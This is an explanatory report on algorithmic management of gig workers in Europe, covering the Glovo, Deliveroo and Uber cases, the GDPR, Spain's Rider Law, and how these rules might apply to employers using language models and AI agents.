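# Algorithmic Management Cases and the Law of General-Purpose AI

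## Work managed by apps and the laws applied to it

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a manager's job: assigning, monitoring, rating and paying for work, and disciplining the people who do it. The companies best known for it are platforms that organise paid work through an app, including Glovo and Deliveroo in food delivery and Uber and Ola in ride-hailing. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts the number of people working through apps in the European Union at about 43 million and describes the same methods spreading to cleaning, care work and translation.

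Italy's data protection authority inspected a delivery platform in July 2019, and from 2020 riders and drivers challenged the software in court. No EU country then had a general statute on artificial intelligence, so judges and regulators applied employment, discrimination and, above all, data protection law. They had to decide what an automated decision is, what a worker may learn about it, and when a person has really reviewed it. The EU adopted its general law on AI, the AI Act, in 2024, and it also covers the models behind today's chatbots.

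### A rider's day

Marta is an invented courier who delivers by bicycle for Glovo in Florence in the spring of 2023, but the software that manages her work is real. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, inspected Glovo's Italian subsidiary, Foodinho, in 2022 and 2023, and its *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* records what the inspectors saw and what the company told them.

The calendar opens for booking at 4 p.m. on Monday and again on Thursday. Riders book slots, usually an hour long, and those with a high "excellence score" get priority. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, riders with lower scores get no slots if higher-scored riders have already filled them. The Garante had already examined this ranking in an earlier case.

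Marta has a slot at seven that evening. She can check in from 25 minutes before the start until 10 minutes after it. She can cancel without penalty up to one minute before, but a missed check-in counts as a no-show. The app may also demand a selfie, which software from the company Jumio compares with an earlier photograph, and if the check fails her booking calendar locks. (In 2022 bugs in the app turned ordinary closures into failed checks, and Foodinho suspended the procedure for some months.)

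Then the matching algorithm, which Glovo calls Jarvis, offers her an order. Foodinho told the inspectors that the algorithm uses the pick-up and delivery points, her vehicle and the distance it can cover, orders already assigned from the same shop, her phone's battery level and the amount of cash she is carrying. The company uses location data from the trip to calculate her pay. Some slots also came with a guaranteed sum, which Foodinho could take away when a courier had orders reassigned.

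The customer taps a thumb up or a thumb down. Marta can see her ratings in her account but cannot tell which order each one came from, so if she thinks one is unfair, she can only send a general objection to a support team.

The thumbs count towards the excellence score, which runs from 0 to 5 and covers her last 28 days on the platform, with recent days counting for more. In Florence, the score was based 45% on the number of orders delivered, 33% on customer feedback, 17% on work in high-demand slots and 5% on no-shows. High-demand slots came to six hours a week, generally Saturday and Sunday dinner, so a rider who never works weekend evenings gets nothing for 17% of the score. The software also rescales each part against all the riders in the city. If the rescaling is linear, and the worst-rated rider in Florence has a 4, the best a 5 and Marta a 4.2, her rating becomes (4.2 − 4) ÷ (5 −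 4) × 5 = 1. Her score can therefore fall when other riders improve, even if her own work doesn't change.

When a Foodinho courier is carrying too much cash at the end of the evening, the system automatically emails her to suspend her account until she deposits the money. It does the same when documents expire or a courier misses a training course, but a person checks the documents before lifting the block. For permanent deactivation, staff periodically search the company's data for misuse. A first email suspends the account and gives the courier six days to answer. An operations team decides the case if the courier replies; otherwise the company sends a termination letter. In 2022 Foodinho blocked 53,861 accounts in Italy and deactivated 6,369. The company counted only 36,545 couriers as active that year, so the first figure must include repeat blocks or accounts that had made no deliveries.

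These details go out of date quickly. Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the score in the Garante's earlier case had five parts, with high-demand shifts weighted at 35% and customers' ratings at only 15%. AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo* reports that Glovo has supposedly removed the score in Spain to comply with a national statute on riders. A ruling on "Glovo's algorithm" therefore applies to one version in one country. The kinds of system change more slowly, and most of those named below come from a survey of European disputes up to April 2023 by Hiessl (2022), in *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*.

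| Step | What the system does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | Ranks workers for access to shifts | Glovo's excellence score; Deliveroo's former reservation system |
| Matching | Offers a job to a particular worker | Glovo's Jarvis; Deliveroo's Frank; Uber's and Ola's matching systems |
| Pay | Sets a price, a bonus or a deduction | Uber's upfront pricing; Ola's earnings profile and penalties |
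| Rating | Turns feedback into a number | Glovo's customer thumbs |
| Fraud and identity checks | Estimates the risk of fraud or compares faces | Ola's fraud probability score; Jumio's selfie check |
| Deactivation | Suspends or closes an account | Uber's automatic blocking of drivers |

### The GDPR in outline

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, governs the handling of personal data, defined broadly as any information about an identified or identifiable person. Glovo says on its *Algorithms* page that Jarvis "doesn't take couriers' personal information into account", but the same page lists the courier's current location and vehicle among the factors Jarvis uses. Both are personal data under the GDPR once the company can link them to a courier.

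The controller is whoever decides why and how personal data are processed, and it has most of the duties. For Marta, the controller is Foodinho, although its Spanish parent owns the platform. The regulation sets out principles (collect no more data than necessary, keep them no longer than necessary), then the rights of individuals, the duties of controllers, the powers of the authorities and the remedies. Article 88 lets each member state add more specific rules for employment, and Italy has done so.

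Five articles recur in almost every platform case:

- Article 13 obliges a controller that collects data from a person to tell that person what it will do with them, including any automated decision-making and the logic involved.
- Article 14 imposes a similar duty where the data come from somebody else, such as a customer who rates a rider.
- Article 15 gives people the right to obtain, on request, a copy of their data and the same kind of information.
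- Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, legislation and explicit consent.
- Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

Each country has a data protection authority to enforce these rules, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. For a company active in several countries, a "one-stop-shop" rule gives the lead to the authority where the company has its main establishment. When 171 French drivers complained about Uber to the French authority, the CNIL, the case went to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, as the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990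 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains. The CNIL still took part in the checks and examined the AP's draft decision, according to its own *Automated decisions* (2026).

The rule has an exception for local matters, which allowed an Italian regulator to deal with a Spanish group. The Garante's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* records that the Spanish authority accepted the Garante's competence in November 2019, because the processing substantially affected only riders working in Italy.

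The GDPR may soon change. On 21 October 2026 the member states settled their negotiating position on a package of amendments, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the amendments are still a proposal.

### Why the claims went through data protection

Employment law was the obvious recourse for a dismissed driver, but minimum wage and holiday pay belong only to employees (or, in Britain, to the intermediate category of "workers"), and platforms classed their riders and drivers as self-employed. To claim these rights, a driver had to prove that the company controlled the work, and the evidence of control was on the company's servers. The GDPR, by contrast, protects any living person whose data a company holds, however their contract classifies them.

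James Farrar, a former Uber driver, learned the value of those records when he and Yaseen Aslam led the British case on whether Uber's drivers are workers. He told Athreya (2021), in *Gig Workers are in the Driver's Seat in Europe*, that Uber came to the tribunal with "sheaves of paper" on every hour he had worked and every job he had accepted or refused. (Athreya sits on the board of the organisation Farrar went on to found.) He had first requested his data in 2016, before the GDPR applied. He explains in the Open Society Foundations' *Fighting for Workers' Right to Data* that even after the tribunals ruled that drivers were entitled to the minimum wage for time logged on, Uber did not share the full log-on and log-off times, so drivers could not work out what it owed them. Farrar's favourite precedent was New York, where data that the city obtained from Uber in 2018 showed that 85% of drivers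 earned less than the minimum wage and that they earned nothing for 42% of their time on the app.

The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union led by Farrar and Aslam, took this reasoning to court in Amsterdam in July 2020, together with the International Alliance of App-based Transport Workers. According to The Next Web's *UK Uber drivers sue company's EU HQ, demand algorithm transparency* (2020), the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said they wanted to prove that Uber acts as an employer and needed the information Uber held about them to do it. The right of access suits that purpose because people don't have to give a reason for using it. The law firm Clifford Chance noted in *UK-based Uber drivers launch Dutch court proceedings to obtain Uber's algorithm* (2020) that British litigants had long used access requests to search speculatively for evidence before a lawsuit.

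The second aim was a "data trust", which would pool drivers' records outside the platforms' control and help with collective bargaining. Relying on the rules on automated decisions was riskier, because they had seen little testing in two years. *Taxi drivers want to know what Uber's algorithms know* (Meyer, 2020) cites one notable exception, a Finnish case about an 83-year-old man refused credit. In October 2020 the ADCU added a claim under Article 22 itself for three British drivers and one from Lisbon whom Uber had dismissed, in one case after its systems detected irregular trips that it associated with fraud (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021).

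Farrar's organisation, Worker Info Exchange, helps workers obtain and use their data, and joined the ADCU in the Dutch test cases. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, took the 171 drivers' complaint to a regulator, which can investigate and impose fines at no cost to the drivers. In Bologna, trade unions sued Deliveroo under discrimination law, so they did not have to show that the software had harmed any particular member. The Garante opened its own inquiries. It opened the later one after press reports that a rider killed on a delivery in Florence had received an automatic message about the deactivation of his account.

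Hiessl points out that most workers' claims sought information rather than a ban on the software. *Data Laws at Work*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes a similar belief common among scholars, that workers who can see the data and know how the systems use it can then rely on ordinary litigation and bargaining. This works only if the records survive. In January 2026, in a suit by four riders in Milan who sought employment status and back pay for 2019 to 2025, Glovo's general manager for Italy stated that the company had deleted its shift data, starting in May 2025, on its own privacy officer's instructions. The judge had asked for those records. According to LaPresse (2026), the company argued that the data ceased to exist when it abolished the incentive system. Data protection law limits storage as well as granting rights of access, so a company can cite the storage limits against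 a worker who requests data. The Garante had faulted Foodinho in 2021 for keeping riders' data too long.

### General-purpose models and agents

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. This report uses "foundation model" as a synonym for "general-purpose AI model". Anthropic's Claude is a current example. The Act as adopted in 2024 does not define an AI agent, which is a system built on such a model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools. For example, Claude Code edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task.

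A provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. Anthropic is the provider of Claude Code, and a bank whose programmers use it is a deployer. Foodinho's position was already close to a deployer's, because it managed Italian riders with a platform that another company owned and ran.

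Algorithmic management and general-purpose AI have started to overlap in the workplace. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, argues that large language models allow decisions about staff to draw on colleagues' feedback, team climate and the quality of communication, which earlier software could not handle well. Marta's score had four inputs with published percentages, but a language model that reads her messages and drafts an assessment has no such list.

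### Events, 2020 to 2026

- **July 2020:** British drivers sue Uber in Amsterdam for their data and an account of its algorithms.
- **September 2020:** Spain's Supreme Court holds that a Glovo rider is an employee.
- **December 2020:** A Bologna court finds Deliveroo's shift-booking system discriminatory.
- **May 2021:** Spain adopts the Rider Law, which gives workers' representatives a right to information about algorithms.
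- **10 June 2021:** The Garante fines Foodinho €2.6 million.
- **4 April 2023:** The Amsterdam Court of Appeal orders Uber and Ola to explain automated decisions to drivers.
- **June and October 2024:** The EU adopts the AI Act, then the Platform Work Directive, its first law with a chapter on algorithmic management.
- **13 November 2024:** The Garante orders a second fine against Foodinho, of €5 million.
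- **2 August 2025:** The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- **June 2026:** The International Labour Organization adopts a convention on platform work.
- **17 August 2026:** The AP fines Uber €824,990,000 for automated deactivations, and Uber appeals.
- **2 December 2026:** The deadline for national laws under the Platform Work Directive passes; a day earlier, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries that had adopted them.

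The AI Act came after the first wave of rulings on riders and drivers but before the largest fine, so the order of events alone does not show whether those cases shaped the law of general-purpose AI. It is also unclear whether their concepts fit general-purpose models, because courts developed them in cases about software that ranks, pays and blocks identifiable people for one company, while a general-purpose model has no fixed task and may serve thousands of deployers at once.

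## Control by algorithm and the right of worker representatives to be informed

Riders and drivers who wanted employees' rights had to show that the company controlled their work, but platforms rarely give orders in person. Courts therefore had to decide whether a company controls workers when its software scores them, tracks their location and logs them off automatically. Spain's Supreme Court gave a detailed answer in September 2020. Within eight months the government had written that answer into a decree-law, which also gave workers' representatives a right to know how such software works.

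### The Glovo judgment

The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 805/2020* (2020) concerns a rider, identified as Arturo, who signed up with Glovo as a self-employed courier in September 2015. He earned €18,184 in the year to October 2017. That month he reported sick by email and Glovo took him off his booked slots. His score was 4.8 on 18 October, 1 on the 21st and 5 on the 25th, the last day he worked. He sued, and two courts in Madrid rejected his claims, the second mainly because it saw Glovo as a technology company that put shops, customers and couriers in touch.

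Spanish law treats paid, voluntary work as employment if it also involves dependence and *ajenidad*, roughly "working for another's account". Dependence means that the worker operates inside somebody else's organisation and under its direction. *Ajenidad* means that the company takes the product of the work, bears the main business risk and owns the essential equipment. The name the parties give their contract doesn't decide whether the work is employment.

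| Factor | Facts | Points towards |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Arturo chose his slots, but working at peak times raised his score, and a high score brought priority for orders | Employment |
| Refusals and rivals | He could turn down orders and work for other platforms | Self-employment |
| Customer ratings | They fed the score and served as supervision | Employment |
| GPS | Glovo could follow each delivery in real time | Employment |
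| Instructions | Glovo set a maximum delivery time and how to address customers, and banned corporate insignia such as T-shirts and caps | Employment |
| Termination | The contract listed 13 grounds, some copied from the statutory list for disciplinary dismissal | Employment |
| Pay | Glovo fixed prices and fees, wrote the invoices that Arturo then sent it, and paid for waiting time | Employment |
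| Damage | Arturo was liable to the customer for lost or damaged goods | Self-employment |
| Equipment | He paid for his motorbike and phone, but the essential asset was the platform | Employment, on balance |

The case is best known for its argument about hours. Arturo's income depended on how many orders he got, and riders with higher scores got them first. One of the score's three inputs was work at peak times, which Glovo called "diamond hours", and missing a booked slot lowered the score by 0.3 points. A rider who did not work at peak times therefore lost future work, and the court concluded that his freedom to choose his hours was largely theoretical.

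The Supreme Court's reasoning is weaker on refusals. It concluded that the scoring system decisively limited Arturo's freedom to refuse orders and to choose his hours. But the trial court had found that between July and October 2017 he dropped eight orders he had already accepted, without any effect on his score.

Much of this was old law. In 1986 the same court had found an employment contract for motorcycle couriers who owned their vehicles but had to phone the company before ten each morning to get the day's trips or face a penalty. In 2017 it found one for interpreters whom an agency contacted through a computer application, and who could decline a job but risked never being called again. Glovo's software served the same purpose as the couriers' phone call and kept a daily record of the result, so "control by algorithm" in Spain is the traditional test of dependence applied to a new kind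 of evidence.

Arturo won the ruling on his status but not on his dismissal claims. An appeal of this type has to cite a conflicting judgment, and his lawyers had cited none on dismissal.

### Uber in London and Amsterdam

Five months later, the UK Supreme Court held unanimously in *Uber BV and others (Appellants) v Aslam and others (Respondents)* (2021) that Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar were "workers", the intermediate category in British employment law. The court relied on five findings. Uber set the fares and dictated the contract terms. It logged drivers off for ten minutes if they declined or cancelled too many trips, and it used passengers' ratings to warn drivers and eventually drop them. It also kept drivers from building relationships with passengers beyond a single ride. The court interpreted the legislation in light of its purpose, which is to protect people in a subordinate position,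 and observed that drivers could in practice earn more only by working longer. The court also held that drivers were working whenever they were logged in, inside their licensed area and willing to take trips, not just while carrying a passenger.

In September 2021 the Dutch union federation FNV won a broader ruling. The Amsterdam District Court's *ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2021:5029* (2021) covered all drivers who had personally contracted with Uber, and held that they were employees under the collective agreement for taxis. Employment under Dutch law requires that one party have authority over the other. The judges thought that authority had become more indirect and often digital, and they found a "modern" form of it in the app. The algorithm decided who was offered which ride. Drivers with an average rating below 4.5 could lose access to the app, while those in the top ranks got priority at Schiphol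 airport. Uber had also told the court that it could, in effect, adjust the app's settings to change which drivers reached those ranks. Because the app worked the same way for all drivers, the court saw no need to examine them individually.

Uber appealed, and several drivers joined on its side. In October 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied nine circumstances that the Dutch Supreme Court had listed in a Deliveroo case earlier that year. Eight concern the work itself, such as who decides the hours and the pay, and on these the court leaned towards employment. The other is whether the person behaves as an entrepreneur in economic life, for example by having several clients. The judges disliked that two drivers doing identical work for Uber could have different legal statuses, and they asked the Supreme Court whether they might ignore a driver's business activity outside Uber. The Supreme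 Court's *ECLI:NL:HR:2025:319* (2025) held that the nine circumstances have no ranking, that outside activity counts, and that identical work can lead to different results.

On 27 January 2026 the Court of Appeal therefore overturned the 2021 judgment and held that the drivers who had joined the appeal were self-employed. It did so, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026), because they had invested in their cars, chose their hours and rides, bore financial risk and often worked on several platforms. The court accepted that other Uber drivers might be employees, but FNV had asked for a declaration about all of them. *Uber drivers are not automatically employees*, a note by the law firm act legal, explains that the court had too little information about individuals or subgroups to say which of them were employees. According to DutchNews.nl's *Uber drivers may or may not be employees,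 appeal court rules* (2026), FNV was considering an appeal to the Supreme Court.

*Legal rights and the labour market in the Dutch context*, a commentary by the research organisation WageIndicator, calls it surprising that the court's explanation gives so little attention to technology. It also objects that buying a car can make a driver more dependent on Uber. This objection has merit, since a driver with a car loan is less free to log off. The Spanish court avoided the problem by comparing the rider's equipment with the platform, which made a motorbike seem trivial. A taxi is a larger investment, so the courts' approaches differ partly because the facts do.

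The Dutch ruling still allows algorithmic control to count as evidence of employment. In 2023 the same court weighed the app's workings with everything else about the job and found that the balance favoured employment. Now a driver's outside business can outweigh that control. This makes group claims much harder, because drivers share the algorithm but have different cars, clients and tax arrangements. *The EU Platform Work Directive* (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026) reports that France reached a conclusion similar to the Dutch one in July 2025, although the directive's presumption of employment may help workers in future cases.

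### The Riders' Law

Spain had by then legislated on the question, which had previously been before the courts. The government, two union confederations and two employers' associations agreed on a text in March 2021, and the official gazette published it on 12 May as BOE's *Real Decreto-ley 9/2021* (2021). Parliament restated it as a law that September (BOE, 2021). The text made two changes to the Workers' Statute, Spain's main employment act.

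The first is a presumption of employment for people paid to deliver goods, if the company organises, directs and controls the work through algorithmic management on a digital platform. It does not cover taxi drivers or cleaners. The control can be indirect or implicit, which codifies the Glovo judgment. According to the preamble, this includes cases where a worker's flexibility is only apparent because using it leads to less work in future. The rule is partly circular, because a rider must show that an algorithm manages the work before the presumption applies. The preamble acknowledges that the rule's effect will depend largely on verifiable information about how the platform operates.

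The other change, the new Article 64.4(d), gives a works council (the body that employees elect to represent them) the right to know the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind algorithms or AI systems that affect decisions on working conditions, hiring or keeping a job, including profiling. The right applies in banks and supermarkets as well as delivery firms. Smaller workplaces may have elected delegates with the same rights, but nobody can use the right in a workplace that has not held an election. Riders whom a platform classed as self-employed had no works council, so they could not use the right to gather evidence that they were employees.

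An individual's right of access under the GDPR gives Marta, the invented courier in Florence, a copy of her own data and, for some automated decisions, an account of the logic. A works council in a Spanish company with the same scoring system would get the four inputs, their percentages, the 28-day window and the rule that high scorers book first, but no personal file. From the percentages, the council could see that 17% of the score depends on weekend dinners, which puts anyone who looks after children on Saturday nights at a disadvantage. Marta could hardly see that from her own ratings. The council's right also applies when a manager takes the final decision, because the software only has to *affect* decisions. But the right covers the rules and not the results, so the council would not learn how many parents had lost shifts. Article 64.4(d) on its own also gives the council no power to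 negotiate or veto.

The Labour Ministry interpreted the duty broadly in its 2022 guide, *Información algorítmica en el ámbito laboral*. It asks employers to name the software and its supplier, and to describe the variables and their weights, the training data, the accuracy measures and the degree of human involvement, but not to disclose source code. According to the preamble to the decree-law, the new right does not affect trade secrets, which gives a reluctant employer grounds to contest almost any item on that list.

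There is little public evidence of how often works councils use their right to be informed. The best-known result is the agreement that Just Eat, which already employed its riders, signed with the unions CCOO and UGT in December 2021. It provided for a joint committee on the algorithm.

When the law took effect in August 2021, Glovo changed its app instead of hiring its riders. Riders could now log in without booking slots and adjust their rates within limits, and Glovo argued that this made them genuinely self-employed. The Labour Inspectorate disagreed and fined the company €79 million in September 2022 and another €57 million in January 2023. In December 2024, a day before its co-founder Oscar Pierre was due to testify in a criminal investigation in Barcelona, Glovo announced that it would employ its riders in Spain. The presumption alone was evidently not enough to make it do so. The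 episode also shows a weakness in using software as evidence, since a company can remove the features a court relied on much faster than a court can examine the new version.

### Unions' information rights in Italy and France

In 2022, Italy's Legislative Decree 104 gave workers and unions a right to similar information. Employers who used automated systems for decisions or monitoring had to disclose the systems' purpose and logic, the categories of data, the main parameters, the level of accuracy and any potentially discriminatory effects. The duty also covered workers who were not formally employees but whose work the company organised, so it could apply to riders.

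Foodinho refused to give branches of the CGIL union confederation in Palermo information about its algorithm. In April 2023 a Palermo court held that this was anti-union conduct, which Italian law lets unions challenge through a dedicated fast procedure, and ordered the company to hand the information over. The same court ruled against Uber Eats in June, and a Turin court ruled against Foodinho in August. These orders are probably the clearest examples in Europe of unions forcing a platform to describe its algorithm. The unions obtained them without any rider first having to prove employment or make a personal data request.

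In May 2023, the Italian government limited the duty to inform to "wholly" automated systems and exempted trade secrets. An employer can now argue that the duty does not apply if a person takes part in the decision, an argument that the wording of the Spanish clause prevents.

French works councils have the right to be consulted before a company introduces new technology, and consultation can delay a project. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's pilot of several AI tools because the council had not finished giving its opinion.

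### An employer with a bought-in language model

Suppose a logistics company in Zaragoza buys access to a general-purpose language model. Every three months, the company uses it to draft an assessment of each driver, graded A to E, from the driver's messages, delivery records and customer complaints. A manager reads and signs each assessment, and drivers graded E lose their bonus. Article 64.4(d) applies even though a manager signs, because the system affects a decision about pay.

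The works council asks for the "parameters". In machine learning that word means the model's internal weights, billions of numbers set during training. The company doesn't have them if it reaches the model over the internet, and the council could do nothing with them anyway. In the sense the Spanish legislature had in mind, parameters are the things that influence the result. The company could hand over:

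- the name and version of the model, and the dates on which the vendor changed it;
- the categories of data that go in, such as messages from the past three months;
- the written instructions (the "prompt") that tell the model what to assess and how to grade;
- the rule that an E costs the bonus, and what the manager must check before signing;
- any tests the company ran, such as how often the same file gets a different grade.

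The statute's word "instructions" fits a prompt almost literally, but a prompt is harder to check than Glovo's percentages were. With the Florence weights, the formula and the data of all the city's riders, a union could recalculate a rider's score and catch a mistake. If a prompt asks for an assessment of "reliability and attitude", nobody can work out from it how much a curt message to a dispatcher lowers the grade. Even if the prompt fixes the weights at 45% and 33%, the rating of each message still comes from the model. The company could therefore disclose every rule it wrote and still be unable to predict a grade.

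For such a system, tests are more useful to the council than the rules. The company could run 200 old files through the model twice and count the grades that change, or swap a man's name for a woman's and compare the results. Article 64.4(d) does not mention tests, although the Ministry's guide covers accuracy. A council that wants tests may have to bargain for them. The company may also need the vendor's help to answer questions about training data, which raises the separate issue of how duties are divided between vendor and employer.

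Informal use is harder to deal with. A manager who pastes a driver's emails into a chatbot and asks whether to renew the contract has also let an AI system affect a decision, but the company may not know. In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court heard a related case in which an employer had allowed staff to use ChatGPT through private accounts, and its works council wanted to block this until it had negotiated. The court refused, largely because the employer could not see what employees did in those accounts and so could not use them to monitor anyone. This reasoning would not help the Zaragoza company, which chose the model, feeds it the drivers' records and keeps the grades.

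Article 26(7) of the AI Act also requires an employer to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk AI system at the workplace. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems meant for evaluating workers' performance or behaviour, for decisions on promotion or dismissal, and for allocating tasks on the basis of personal traits or behaviour, so the grading system would probably qualify. The duty covers workplaces without a works council, but it only requires the employer to tell people that they will be subject to the system, not to disclose its parameters or rules. The Act lets member states keep laws that are more favourable to workers, so representatives could still use the Spanish right to obtain the prompt. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for these high-risk uses, including this duty, until 2 December 2027.

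### An agent that hires people

An AI agent can also give the instructions. For example, a retailer might use an agent to get photographs of shelves in forty shops. The agent posts the tasks on a marketplace, picks people from the replies, sets a price, rejects blurred pictures and releases payment. It has no legal personality and cannot be an employer, so a court would attribute its acts to a company, which could be the retailer or the marketplace.

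The Spanish factors give a workable first answer. If someone takes one photograph and never hears from the agent again, the relationship involves little more than a price and a quality check, which looks like a sale of services. But if the agent kept notes on who was fast, offered those people work first and stopped writing to the rest, the photographers would be in the same position as the interpreters in 2017, who were free to refuse work but risked not getting another call. A court could then find that they were employees even without a formal score. The Spanish presumption would not apply, because taking photographs is not delivery.

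The marketplace might be the employer instead. Drimble's *Hof geeft vakbonden gelijk* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Amsterdam appeal court held that people who work through the shift platform Temper have an agency-work contract with Temper. In agency work the intermediary is the employer while the client directs the work, and an agent that sends instructions to a worker could take the client's place. The Dutch Uber ruling, however, makes employment less likely for someone who takes tasks from twenty companies' agents, because having many clients is evidence of entrepreneurship. That holds even if all twenty agents run on the same model and judge the worker in much the same way.

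The right to collective information is harder to apply here, because the photographers share no workplace and elect no council that could receive the information required by Article 64.4(d). Article 26(7) requires notice to workers at "the workplace", a phrase that does not fit strangers recruited online well. Yet the Act's high-risk list includes software for selecting applicants, under a heading that also covers access to self-employment.

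The retailer would also have few rules to disclose. Glovo's staff chose the weights before any rider got a score, but the retailer gave its agent a goal, a budget and access to a payment account, and the agent worked out its own criteria as it went. Those criteria may have favored people with newer phones, or people who answered within five minutes. The retailer can hand over the goal, the budget and the list of tools, but the criteria, if they were written down at all, are in the log of what the agent did. A legal right to "parameters, rules and instructions" would give worker representatives the criteria only if the retailer had kept that log, and Glovo's deletion of its Italian shift data shows how easily such records disappear.

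## Profiling: from riders' scores to models trained on personal data

Article 64.4(d) lets a Spanish works council see the rules of a scoring system, but it does not limit what an employer may score. Many of the limits on scoring come from data protection law, through the concept of profiling. Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, in particular to analyse or predict their performance at work, economic situation, health, preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location or movements.

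Foodinho's software profiles Marta when it turns her deliveries, no-shows and customer ratings into a score. Storing her phone number is not profiling, because it evaluates nothing about her. If the calendar then shows her no Saturday slots because riders with higher scores have taken them, the company has also made a decision about her. The GDPR covers profiling even without such a decision, so a company that scored its riders and ignored the scores would still be profiling them. Under guidelines that European regulators revised in 2018, profiling also depends on purpose. A company that sorts customers by age just to count them is not necessarily profiling them, but one that does so to predict their behaviour is.

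Under the GDPR, a company that profiles people often has to carry out an impact assessment first, and must let them object if its legal basis is legitimate interests. According to the preamble, the company should also use sound statistical procedures, correct errors and prevent discriminatory effects.

### Deliveroo's booking ranking

An Italian court applied discrimination law to a discriminatory ranking before the Garante had fined anyone for one. Three Bologna branches of the CGIL union confederation sued Deliveroo in December 2019 over the way riders booked shifts, and the judge ruled on 31 December 2020. The law journal article *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021) calls it probably the first European ruling on algorithmic discrimination.

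The Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (2021) describes how Deliveroo opened the next week's calendar in stages every Monday. The 15% of riders with the best statistics could book from 11 a.m., the next 25% from 3 p.m. and everyone else from 5 p.m. The statistics used two indices. Reliability fell when a rider booked a session and did not log in within its first 15 minutes. The other index counted how often the rider was available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday. A rider who testified estimated that the 11 a.m. group could book up to 40 hours, the 3 p.m. group 13 to 17, and the last group one or two.

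IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020) is subtitled "Frank is a discriminatory algorithm". But Deliveroo told the court that Frank only assigned orders and had nothing to do with these statistics, and the court condemned the booking system.

This example uses invented riders and numbers. The formula is also invented, because Deliveroo never told the court how it calculated the indices. A zone has 20 riders, so three can book at 11 a.m., five at 3 p.m. and twelve at 5 p.m. Each rider booked 20 one-hour sessions in the past fortnight. Reliability is the share of those sessions that the rider attended, and the other index is the same for everyone. This week a rider needs a reliability of at least 98% for the first group and 93% for the second.

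| Rider (invented) | Sessions missed | Reason | Reliability | Can book from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 0 | | 20/20 = 100% | 11 a.m. |
| Fabio | 2 | Overslept | 18/20 = 90% | 5 p.m. |
| Gianni | 2 | Flu | 18/20 = 90% | 5 p.m. |
| Irene | 2 | Strike | 18/20 = 90% | 5 p.m. |
| Luca | 2 | The app crashed | Corrected to 100% | 11 a.m. |

At €10 an hour, Irene loses €20 by striking. By the witness's estimates, she may then book only two hours the following week instead of 40, which would cost her another €380.

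Deliveroo argued that its system could not discriminate because the company neither knew nor wanted to know why a rider was absent. The judge, Chiara Zompì, found the potential for discrimination in this "blindness". Treating a striker or a sick rider like someone who skips a shift for a trivial reason puts them at a particular disadvantage, which is indirect discrimination. She thought the blindness was a choice, as Luca's row shows, because the company could take reasons into account when it wanted to. Deliveroo's own witness said that staff corrected the statistics in two cases, a site crash and an accident that prevented a rider from working consecutive shifts.

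Deliveroo also said that a rider could log in during a strike and deliver nothing. But the app accepted a log-in only from inside the delivery zone, so a striker would have had to turn up for work. Cancelling early would have let the company replace the strikers. The judge had no figures on how many riders had lost hours this way. She relied on how the system worked and on testimony, including that of a union official who said that some riders were reluctant to strike because of their statistics. This evidence shifted the burden of proof to Deliveroo, which offered little beyond the claim that its riders were self-employed.

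Deliveroo had dropped the ranking on 2 November 2020, but the judge ruled anyway because the company had never conceded that the ranking was unlawful. She awarded the unions €50,000 and ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision. In November 2023 a court in Palermo applied similar law to Foodinho and found three of the four inputs to the excellence score discriminatory: orders delivered, high-demand hours and no-shows.

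The company could correct the ranking by leaving justified absences out of the calculation, which would make Irene's and Gianni's reliability 18/18, or 100%. But it would then have to know who was on strike and who was ill, and the GDPR gives special protection to data about health and trade union membership. A company that wants to avoid collecting such data can stop ranking riders by attendance, as Deliveroo did.

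### The Garante's three decisions

The Garante inspected Deliveroo in June 2019 and Foodinho a month later, and fined both in 2021. Nardocci (2021) discusses the two orders in terms of constitutional equality as well as data protection.

| | Foodinho, June 2021 | Deliveroo, July 2021 | Foodinho, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | €2.6 million | €2.5 million | €5 million |
| Riders | About 19,000 | About 8,000 | Over 35,000 |
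| What the software scored | Deliveries, customer and restaurant feedback, high-demand work | Reliability and availability at peak times | Deliveries, customer feedback, high-demand work, no-shows |
| Main failings | Transparency, security, storage, impact assessment, safeguards | Transparency, excessive location data, storage, impact assessment | Also accuracy, facial recognition and data sent to third parties |
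| Main orders | Check the algorithms for errors and discrimination | Check the algorithms' accuracy periodically | Stop facial recognition, rewrite automatic messages, limit GPS |

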